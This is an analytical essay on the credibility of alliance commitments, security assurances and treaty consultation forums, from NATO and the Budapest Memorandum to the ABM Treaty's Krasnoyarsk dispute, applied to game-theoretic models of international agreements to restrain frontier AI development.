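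This bias is probably worse for recent decades. By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Wars between states became rarer while alliances became more common. NATO is not among the tested alliances. Its response to the September 2001 attacks doesn't count because the data include only wars between states.

Storm argues that alliances should get credit for the attacks they deter. That is fair in principle, but it is hard to tell a deterred attack from one that nobody wanted to make. Iceland has belonged to NATO since 1949 and no one has invaded it, but the treaty may not be the reason. Untested promises therefore can't all be counted as kept, or all as broken. Neither 50% nor 74.5% is the chance that a particular ally would honour a particular treaty.

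### Do defence pacts deter attack?

A better test of deterrence compares states that have allies with states that do not, in peacetime as well as in war. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Leeds (2003) found that the effect depends on what the allies have promised. A state is less likely to become the target of a military dispute if others have promised to defend it. But a potential attacker is more likely to start one if its own allies have promised to join in or to stay neutral. These effects may cancel out in studies that lump all alliances together.

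Preparation also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises later work by Leeds and co-authors on disputes between 1816 and 2000. A state whose alliance required a high level of peacetime military coordination was 23% less likely to become a target than one whose alliance required little. The ally's strength and the similarity of the two governments' foreign policies could partly substitute for each other, with each mattering more when the other was lacking.

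Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, compared Fearon's two signals. A public alliance ties hands, while moving nuclear weapons to an ally's territory is largely a sunk cost. They identified 23 such deployments between 1945 and 2000. Countries that hosted the weapons were attacked about as often as countries that did not, but having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack. The comparison favours treaties, though a nuclear power may send weapons to the allies it considers most exposed, which could hide some of the benefit of deploying them.

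All of this research faces the same difficulty, because governments don't form alliances at random. A state that expects an attack has the strongest reason to look for allies, which can make alliances seem useless or even dangerous. But a powerful state may refuse to protect a country that it expects to be attacked, which makes alliances look better than they are. In the online textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, Williams still describes the question of whether alliances deter war as unsettled. The evidence linking specific promises to fewer attacks is stronger than the evidence that alliances in general bring peace.

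### Entrapment, reckless allies and free riding

A strong promise can also be dangerous for the state that makes it. In the worked example, an ally that would suffer a reputational cost of 3 for breaking its promise fights a war that is worth 3 to it and costs 5. It ends up 2 worse off than if it had never signed and had stayed out. Political scientists call this entrapment. It happens only when deterrence fails, and it results from a credible promise by an ally whose own stake is too small to justify fighting.

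In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that entrapment is rare, at least for the United States, which has defence pacts with more than 60 countries. He found only five episodes since 1945 in which alliances might have pulled the country into a conflict, including the Vietnam War, and he considers even those doubtful. One reason he gives is that American governments write loopholes into their treaties. But these loopholes also make the American promise less certain for the ally. A weaker country might not be able to insist on such loopholes in its own treaties.

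A promise of support can also encourage the ally to take risks. In July 1914 Germany assured Austria-Hungary of its backing against Serbia, whatever the consequences. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia three weeks later, and within days most of Europe was at war. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2012) looks for this pattern in data from 1816 to 2000. What Benson calls "compellent" alliances support a member that wants to change the existing order by force or threats. When that support was unconditional, members were 249% more likely to start a conflict. But states planning a war may seek out such promises, so the alliances may not have caused the aggression.

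Compellent alliances that attached conditions to their support showed no clear link with conflict, and such conditions are the obvious remedy. When the United States agreed to defend Taiwan in 1954, it also obtained a written understanding that Taiwan's government would not attack mainland China without American agreement. A defence pact that covers only unprovoked attacks does something similar, although the parties may disagree about who provoked whom.

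Free riding means relying on an ally's protection while spending too little on one's own defence. Morrow rejects the premise of the usual explanation, which treats security as a public good that every member of an alliance enjoys whether or not it has paid. A tank brigade in Poland does much more for Poland than for Portugal, so a protector can favour the allies that contribute. Sorg's doctoral dissertation also casts doubt on the psychology behind free riding. Using opinion data and a survey experiment, it found that hosting foreign troops or nuclear weapons made citizens feel less need for defence spending but didn't necessarily make them feel better protected, so they may want less defence for other reasons.

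*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a credible nuclear guarantee may lead the protected state to distance itself from its protector, limit what the protector may do, or acquire nuclear weapons of its own. The paper uses this to explain why some credible guarantees failed to reassure allies. The reaction makes sense if the protected state fears that its protector would turn a local war into a nuclear one.

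### Doubts about the United States since 2025

NATO's credibility depends heavily on the United States, its strongest member. In June 2025, on his way to a NATO summit in The Hague, President Trump told reporters that there were "numerous definitions" of Article 5. The summit's declaration reaffirmed the article, and members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Trump's remark didn't change the treaty, but remarks like this reduce the audience cost that is supposed to make the promise credible, because a president who has already told voters he may not fight loses less of their support by staying out.

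To limit the damage a president can do, Congress passed a law in December 2023 that prevents a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law makes formal withdrawal harder, but it can't force a president to send troops. Democratic institutions may also do less for credibility than the theory of audience costs suggests. *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute on conflict, attributes reliability to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than to its domestic institutions.

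These doubts also apply to extended deterrence, the use of one's own forces, including nuclear weapons, to deter attacks on allies. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (May 2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the credibility of U.S. extended deterrence was fading as the administration openly reconsidered its alliances. More than a year later, Rühle's *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) still found "palpable anxiety" among allies in Europe and Asia. The administration has explicitly said the policy will continue, but Rühle is unsure whether it can escape the general decline in transatlantic relations. He is even more worried by academics who want the United States to end its nuclear guarantees.

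Most of this evidence, including the European reluctance to use Article 4 in November 2026, concerns the fears of allies and the opinions of analysts. Russia's view of the guarantee matters more for deterrence but is much harder to observe. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that American retaliation needed to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians, but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. If he was right, NATO could keep deterring Russia long after its members stopped feeling safe.

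Allies may still act on their fears. CNAS says that people in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine now seriously consider acquiring their own nuclear arsenals. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* is less pessimistic about America's closest partners. It notes that doubts about American reliability long predate Trump, and that President Biden withdrew from Afghanistan without consulting countries that had fought there. The doubts have grown much sharper under Trump, whose talk of annexing Greenland alarmed allies, but the article finds that the core allies have not simply hedged in response.

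## How have hostile states assured and consulted one another?

A promise to an ally has to reassure a state that fears its protector won't defend it, while a promise to an adversary has to reassure a state that fears the country making the promise. Much of what makes a country a good ally therefore makes its assurances to rivals harder to believe. For example, a large army near a country's border makes a promise to defend that country more credible, but a promise not to invade it less credible.

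Political scientists mostly study threats and assurances separately, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) criticises the field for paying far more attention to threats than to promises of restraint. Reid Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* treats reassurance and deterrence as complements, and suggests that limits on conventional forces can both reassure an adversary and stabilise deterrence.

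### The assurance dilemma

A threat works only if the target believes it will be safe once it complies. Suppose a strong state demands that a weaker one give up a weapons programme. The weaker state would lose 3 units of value by giving up the programme and 10 by being punished. If it expects a 60% chance of punishment for refusing and a 10% chance even if it complies, its expected loss is 6 from refusing and 4 from complying, so it complies. Now suppose the strong state doubles its forces. The weaker state then expects a 90% chance of punishment if it refuses, but also a 70% chance if it complies, because nothing would stop such a powerful neighbour from making new demands. Its expected loss is now 9 from refusing and 10 from complying, so it refuses, even though the threat has become more credible.

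In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested parts of this logic on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some were told that China had military superiority in the region, others that the United States did. They were also told either that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, or that it had made further demands after the deal.

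Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.4 on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping its deal with Vietnam raised the assurance's credibility by about 0.3 without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority also made them less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore confirms that strength weakens assurances, but not that it makes coercion fail. The respondents were also ordinary citizens deciding about islands that another country administered, which is easier than giving up one's own weapons.

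Real crises give some support to the stronger claim. Cebul and colleagues cite a study of the Korean War that found Mao Zedong stopped believing American promises of restraint once American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950. He had concluded that war with the United States would come whatever he did.

*When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly, 2025), the introduction to a book on coercion, argues that the steps a government takes to make a threat believable undermine its promise not to punish a target that complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. He also explains why a target might suffer after complying. It often faces several demands backed by the same punishment. South Africa's apartheid government saw no point in giving up its nuclear programme under pressure in the 1980s, because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. A third country may also attack on its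 own, as Israel might have done while Iran negotiated with the United States. And a confession can reveal misdeeds that the other side didn't know about. Iraq in the 1990s admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. When that brought no relief, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

Pauly finds that governments can reduce these fears. The Obama administration made clear that its talks with Iran concerned the nuclear programme, not missiles or foreign policy, and it separated the nuclear sanctions from the others. Iran accepted limits on the programme in 2015. American and British officials privately showed Libya their intelligence on the smuggling network that supplied its nuclear programme, so Libya knew that a confession would reveal little new. Libya agreed to abandon the programme in 2003.

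The evidence for the theory is mixed. Iran also scaled back its work on a weapon in 2003 under the threat of invasion, when nobody had tried to reassure it, although it moved some of the work into activities it could more easily deny. The successful assurances also didn't last. American and British aircraft helped to topple the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, in 2011, and the United States withdrew from the Iranian deal in 2018. Both cases may make other governments less willing to give up a weapon in return for safety.

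### Promises not to use nuclear weapons

In April 1995 the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises promised not to use nuclear weapons against its non-nuclear members. The UN Security Council took note of their statements in Resolution 984. The five powers made these promises then because the treaty's members were about to decide how long to extend it. The following month the members extended it indefinitely.

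China's promise had no conditions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States made an exception for any state that attacked them or their allies in association or alliance with a nuclear power. All five also said they would seek action by the Security Council if someone attacked a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons, though each of them can veto such action. The promises were declarations by individual governments, and non-nuclear states have asked for a treaty for decades. Members of the regional ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean have something close to one, because all five powers have ratified a protocol that forbids using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against them.

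No nuclear power has broken the assurance by using a nuclear weapon. This is weak evidence that the promise works, because they had already gone half a century without using one before the Council took note of it. The exception may also cover more cases than it appears to. In November 2024 Russia changed its nuclear doctrine so that aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support counts as a joint attack. In the same week Ukraine began firing American and British long-range missiles at targets inside Russia.

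### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had received similar promises a few months before Resolution 984. The Soviet Union's breakup left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the NPT. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994.

The National Security Archive's *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) reproduces the text, which is barely two pages long. The three powers promised to:

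1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
3. refrain from using economic pressure to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
4. seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
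5. not use nuclear weapons against it, with the same exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear power.

In the sixth paragraph, all four countries agree to consult if a situation "raises a question concerning these commitments".

Only the fourth promise involves helping Ukraine, and it applies only to nuclear aggression. If Russia invaded with conventional forces, the memorandum obliged Britain and the United States only to consult. No version contains a promise to defend Ukraine. This is easy to miss because the English title refers to security "assurances", while the equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for "guarantees".

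In late February 2014 Russian troops began seizing Crimea. Ukraine called for consultations in Kyiv, but Russia refused to take part, according to the Ukrainian account in UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Situation in Ukraine* (2014). On 5 March the US secretary of state, John Kerry, hosted a meeting in Paris instead. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city that day and spoke to Kerry privately, but The Sofia Globe's *US, UK, Ukraine urge direct Kyiv-Moscow talks* (2014) reports that he didn't attend the meeting. The US, UK and Ukraine called for direct talks between Ukraine and Russia and for international observers, as the UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014) records. Russia annexed Crimea less than two weeks later. Observers arrived in Ukraine that month but never got into Crimea.

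On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced a fourth attempt to convene the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine initiates consultations in the framework of the Budapest Memorandum* (2022) quotes him as saying that three attempts since 2014 had failed. Russia launched its full-scale invasion five days later. Online.ua's *Zelenskyy harshly rebuked the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum* reports him complaining that nobody had come to consultations or answered Ukraine's letters. His complaint overlooks the meeting in Paris, though Russia did not take part in it.

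Russia broke its promise not to use force. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* points out that Russia also broke its duty to consult. Lavrov claimed in 2016 that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum's second paragraph contradicts this.

Lawyers still debate whether the memorandum is a treaty. Grant, writing in the *Polish Yearbook of International Law*, uses it as a test case for distinguishing legal instruments from political ones. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations only in October 2014, after the annexation. But its legal status probably made little difference to Russia's decision, since the UN Charter, which is undisputedly binding, also forbids invading a neighbour.

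Russia's assurances to Ukraine were meant to last indefinitely, but once the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, it had nothing left to withhold if Russia went back on them. The Budapest Memorandum's consultation paragraph couldn't correct this imbalance, because it set no place or deadline for a meeting and no penalty for a party that stayed away.

Still, the Budapest Memorandum is poor evidence against security guarantees, because Ukraine never received one. It doesn't show that keeping the weapons would have protected Ukraine either, since Ukraine would have had to gain control of them and then maintain them, probably against both American and Russian opposition. And one refusal to consult is weak evidence about forums where rivals already meet regularly.

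### A standing forum for two superpowers

The Soviet Union and the United States created such a forum during the Cold War. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would start a nuclear war if it could not protect itself from retaliation. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance. Each country sent a commissioner with a staff of advisers. They met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

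In its first decade the commission dealt with complaints from both sides. The Americans objected in 1975 that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets complained about covers that hid American missile silos from their satellites, and the United States eventually made the covers much smaller. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol*, the Carter administration claimed in 1979 that, for every activity the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped or later information had settled the concern. The administration had an interest in making this claim because it was trying to persuade the Senate to ratify another arms treaty.

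### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. A nationwide missile defence would need large radars to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors, and radars on the border were vulnerable and less useful for this. Because large radars take years to build, the rule also gave each side years of warning if the other began to build a national defence. The Krasnoyarsk station stood deep inland and looked across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory towards the north-east.

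The United States took the matter to the commission. According to a classified report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets replied that the station would track objects in space. That purpose would have exempted it from the treaty's rule on location, and satellite photographs of the building could not show what it was for.

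The American report concluded that the radar couldn't track space launches. But *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* reported that British officials who examined the intelligence found the Soviet explanation "plausible" and thought the radar was unlikely to direct interceptors. The head of the US arms control agency answered that senior American officials were unanimous about the violation, though experts differed on some points. The strongest evidence was probably the station's design, which was identical to that of half a dozen Soviet early-warning radars that stood where the treaty allowed.

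By then, President Reagan's administration had publicly accused the Soviets of cheating. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that such accusations made useful private discussion harder. Some officials wanted to abolish the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said it was a technical forum for discussing ambiguities, but the problem was violations. In March 1984, by contrast, the Federation of American Scientists called the radar an isolated case that the two governments could settle by negotiation.

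Documents from Moscow show that Perle was right about the violation. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control official on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland (Katayev, 1986). He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space tracking and disputed them. The Soviets apparently put the radar there because building in the Arctic would have cost far more, so the American fear of a secret national defence was probably mistaken.

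In September 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site, where they saw two empty building shells. Construction stopped the next month. In November six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, sent the Soviet leadership a memo on how to settle the dispute over the radar. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* gives the text. The officials wanted the United States to make concessions on its own new radars in Greenland and Britain, which it defended as upgrades of old ones. As a last resort, they suggested, the Soviets could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as untrue, which comes close to admitting the one about Krasnoyarsk, and proposed leaving those others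 to the consultative commission to keep them from disturbing the coming summit.

The Soviet Union made the second offer publicly in July 1988. Its negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said it would take down the radar in a verifiable way if the United States observed the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* notes that he still denied any violation.

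Meanwhile, Washington was debating whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled it to suspend some or all of the treaty. Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) reports that most of the experts involved thought the radar met the legal definition. But no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and opponents warned that declaring a breach without responding to it would look weak. The two countries then met in Geneva from 24 to 31 August for their regular review of the treaty. The Soviets suggested giving Americans a role at the station to ensure it served only permitted purposes. The United States insisted on demolition, and the review ended without a joint statement.

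Reagan left office without declaring a material breach. Instead, his administration told the Soviets that it would conclude no further strategic weapons treaty until they tore down the buildings and destroyed their foundations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow dropped its conditions in September 1989. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an "open violation" of the treaty and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The claim about needing four years is hard to believe, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The two sides signed their next strategic arms treaty, START I, in July 1991.

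More than six years passed between the detection of the radar and the admission. The commission let the United States complain immediately to someone who had to answer, but the settlement came through foreign ministers, after a change of leadership in Moscow and when the Soviets had a treaty to gain from it. Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar had made Washington wary of signing further agreements. But the two countries had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, while the radar was still standing, so the American pressure applied only to long-range weapons.

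### Consultation under other treaties

Other treaties between rivals contain weaker or more specialised duties to consult, and few of them have had a forum like the commission.

| Provision | Who handles a complaint | Open or private | Difficult test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973), Article IV | The two leaders | Private | Middle East war, October 1973 | Urgent letters, but also a nuclear alert |
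| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article V | A meeting of members, on request | Open to all members | Cuba's complaint, 1997 | No conclusion |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article IX | The states concerned, or the executive council | Either | Questions to Russia, 2021 | A quick reply that settled nothing |
| Early notification convention (1986) | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Reports go to affected states | Radioactive cloud over Europe, 2017 | No state admitted an accident |

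The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first of these agreements in June 1973. It obliges them to begin urgent consultations whenever there seems to be a risk of nuclear war, but creates no body to hold them. It was tested that October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that he might send troops to Egypt alone if the Americans would not join him. American officials raised the alert level of their forces before replying. Their reply cited the agreement in warning the Soviets against acting alone. The next day the Security Council approved a UN force instead, and the crisis eased. The two governments would almost certainly have exchanged letters without the agreement, but it allowed the Americans to cite a commitment the Soviets had signed.

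Cuba asked for a meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention after accusing the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks many crops. In October 1996 an American crop-spraying plane had crossed Cuba with permission, and the crew of a Cuban airliner saw it release a mist. Cuban farmers found the insect two months later. The United States said that the pilot had released smoke to make his plane visible. Members of the convention met in Geneva in August 1997, ten months after the flight. Most of the governments that later sent in assessments saw no link between the plane and the pest. In December the British chairman reported that the members could reach no definite conclusion because of the technical complexity and the passage of time. The convention has no inspectors, so nobody independent had collected insects while the evidence was fresh. Russia used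 the same article in 2022 to accuse the United States of running biological weapons work in Ukraine, and that meeting also ended without agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much larger system for checking compliance. Under Article IX a member must answer another member's question about compliance within ten days, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The organisation that runs the convention employs inspectors and works with a network of laboratories. In 2020 its tests confirmed that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent. A year later 45 countries sent Russia formal questions about the case. The deadline forced Russia to reply within days, but it replied mostly with questions of its own, and the convention couldn't compel a more informative answer. No member requested a short-notice inspection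 in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires less. After the explosion at Chernobyl that April, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later. If an accident is likely to send significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must tell the affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency when and where it happened and what they need to know to protect people. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

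A country that files a report under this convention isn't admitting to breaking a treaty, so reporting is easier than answering an accusation. Other countries can also detect many releases themselves. Even so, when a faint cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe in autumn 2017 and measurements suggested it came from the southern Urals, Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is more like this convention than like the old commission.

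### What made a forum useful

Privacy made it easier for the United States to shrink its silo covers, and for the Soviets to stop testing a radar, because neither had to admit publicly that the other had been right. Once the Krasnoyarsk dispute was public, Moscow could not back down without humiliation. But privacy can also protect a violator. Both houses of Congress voted publicly to back Reagan's finding, which may have helped convince the Soviets that the Senate would not approve a new treaty while the radar stood.

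Technical staff mattered most when evidence could disappear quickly. An insect infestation spreads and a nerve agent breaks down, so an investigation may come too late if it has to wait for diplomats to convene. A concrete building in Siberia, by contrast, would still be there years later. The superpowers also had their own satellites and experts. An agreement that included weaker states would need someone to collect and assess evidence for them.

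Regular meetings made it easier to raise a suspicion. Poland chose not to invoke Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty after Russian missiles fell on its territory, possibly because a special meeting might have exposed disagreement among its allies. Ellis, however, could raise the Krasnoyarsk radar with Starodubov through an existing channel. Regular meetings were also harder to refuse. Lavrov only had to decline an invitation, whereas a Soviet commissioner who stopped attending would have abandoned a body his government used for its own complaints.

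Assurances and consultation helped little unless evidence could settle the question. The ABM Treaty's limit on where large radars could be built was simple, but it had an exception for space tracking, so the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk became one about intentions. A ban on all large radars in the interior, whatever their purpose, would have removed that excuse. The drafters of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. Inspectors could check a limit on the number of chips in a data centre by counting them, but a ban on training models for military purposes would let a state claim that a model had some other purpose, as Moscow did with its radar.

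## Could binding assurances make restraint on frontier AI stable?

Members of an alliance such as NATO promise to help each other against outsiders. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would, like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, mainly limit what its own members do, so each member would have to rely on the same rivals it fears.

The record of alliances is a poor guide to how often states would keep an AI agreement. Everyone can see when an ally stays at home while others fight, but a member of an AI agreement could do something forbidden inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside. Alliances also demand sacrifices only on the rare occasions when a war requires them, whereas an AI agreement would ask states to pass up an advantage every day.

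An AI disaster may also be an accident. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that released anthrax in Sverdlovsk and killed many people. Threats of punishment can make a government more careful, but they also give it a reason to hide accidents. The Soviet government hid this one by blaming the deaths on contaminated meat.

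### Four assurances a rival might need

Before restraining its frontier AI development, a government might want its rival to promise four things: that it isn't racing in secret, that it won't use a lead for coercion, that it won't attack facilities that comply with the agreement, and that it will help in an incident or against a non-member. The first three are negative assurances, and the last is a positive one, like an ally's promise of help.

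*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches institutions that could assure governments that nobody is training frontier models in secret. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

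That argument weakens if developers learn to do more with less compute. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even full compliance with a limit on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A state could therefore keep its promise about compute and still pull ahead.

The state in second place would therefore also want to know what the leader plans to do with its lead. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the leader could install its model on secure chips in the rival's territory and give up the power to withdraw it. The rival could use the model but not copy or alter it. Alternatively, the chips could block a very large training run from starting until several states had approved it. *The IAEA Solution* models a simpler bargain, in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology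 and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

American statements have made it harder to believe a US promise not to exploit a lead in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei, long before he called for pacing, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who had read that essay would want more than a verbal assurance.

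Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes to stop their progress. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. An AI agreement that protected only compliant facilities would give each side a reason to declare its data centres, since undeclared ones would have no protection. But Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The incentive to attack could also be strong. In Root's model of a single round of the race, the two economies grow fastest if both sides cooperate, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

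Help could mean sharing technical information after an AI system escapes control, working together against terrorists who are using AI to make a biological weapon, or responding jointly to a country outside the agreement. Finke imagines a lagging non-member that acquires enough chips to match the leading members. The leading members would then be tempted to leave the agreement to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving. A promise to consult and respond together would give a worried member an alternative to leaving.

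### How much trust restraint requires

The table illustrates what these assurances could achieve. It gives one state's payoff, in invented units, for each combination of the two states' choices. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, because the state's best result is joint restraint and its worst is restraining alone. If the rival restrains with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when p is at least two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 60% will race, even though it would prefer joint restraint.

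Early warning reduces the trust required. If the state would discover a breach soon enough to restart its own programme, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. The expected payoff of restraint would then be 1 + 3p, and the state would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would also show restraint.

A promise not to exploit a lead could also raise that payoff, because falling behind is less harmful if the leader leaves others alone. But the state would have to rely on this promise just after its rival had broken the agreement, when it would have little reason to trust the rival. Warning from the state's own sources doesn't require that trust.

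The promise not to attack compliant facilities protects the value of joint restraint. If fear of an attack reduced that value from 4 to 3.5, a state would have to be 80% sure of its rival's restraint before restraining itself. If the value fell to 3, it would have to be certain. The promise of help also matters because a non-member that was catching up would reduce the value of joint restraint in a similar way.

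In these calculations, a state does worse by racing alone than by restraining together with its rival. If racing alone instead yielded 5, the state would gain 1 by racing even if it were certain that the rival would restrain, so trust alone would not prevent racing. Deterring the state would require the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss to exceed 1. If the loss were 2, the chance of detection would have to be above one-half.

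Trust still matters when there is a penalty for racing. If a state loses 2 when caught and the chance of detection is 75%, its expected payoff from racing alone falls to 3.5. It should then restrain itself only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too.

### Why the bargain may weaken over time

The working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a similar game for two countries that pause frontier development. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a joint race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. A secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, or 0.7 more than complying. But if the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the violator gets 1.0, which is 2.2 less than if the advance had gone unanswered. Cheating therefore stops being profitable when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32% (0.7 divided by 2.2).

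The threat to restart is credible because the betrayed country does better by racing than by waiting. But at a detection rate of 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its survival would probably insist on a much higher detection rate.

A breach must be detected within the breakout time, which is the time from the start of the breach until the violator gains an irreversible advantage. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had paused. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the same breach would take only 5.7 months two years later. A shorter breakout time requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost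 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start.

Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the violator can use it before anyone builds a more advanced system. In the example, even if a follower secretly catches up, the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. More generally, an agreement that is stable when countries sign it may become unstable over time, even if nobody has cheated. A limit on new chips would slow that change.

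Even with good monitoring, both countries could still race in this game, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Other models estimate how much safety developers would sacrifice if no agreement restrained them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

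A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If one team succeeds, the losing teams get 1 minus their "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases more teams do too. Information can also increase the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind, and a close race is more likely than one in which both teams are weak.

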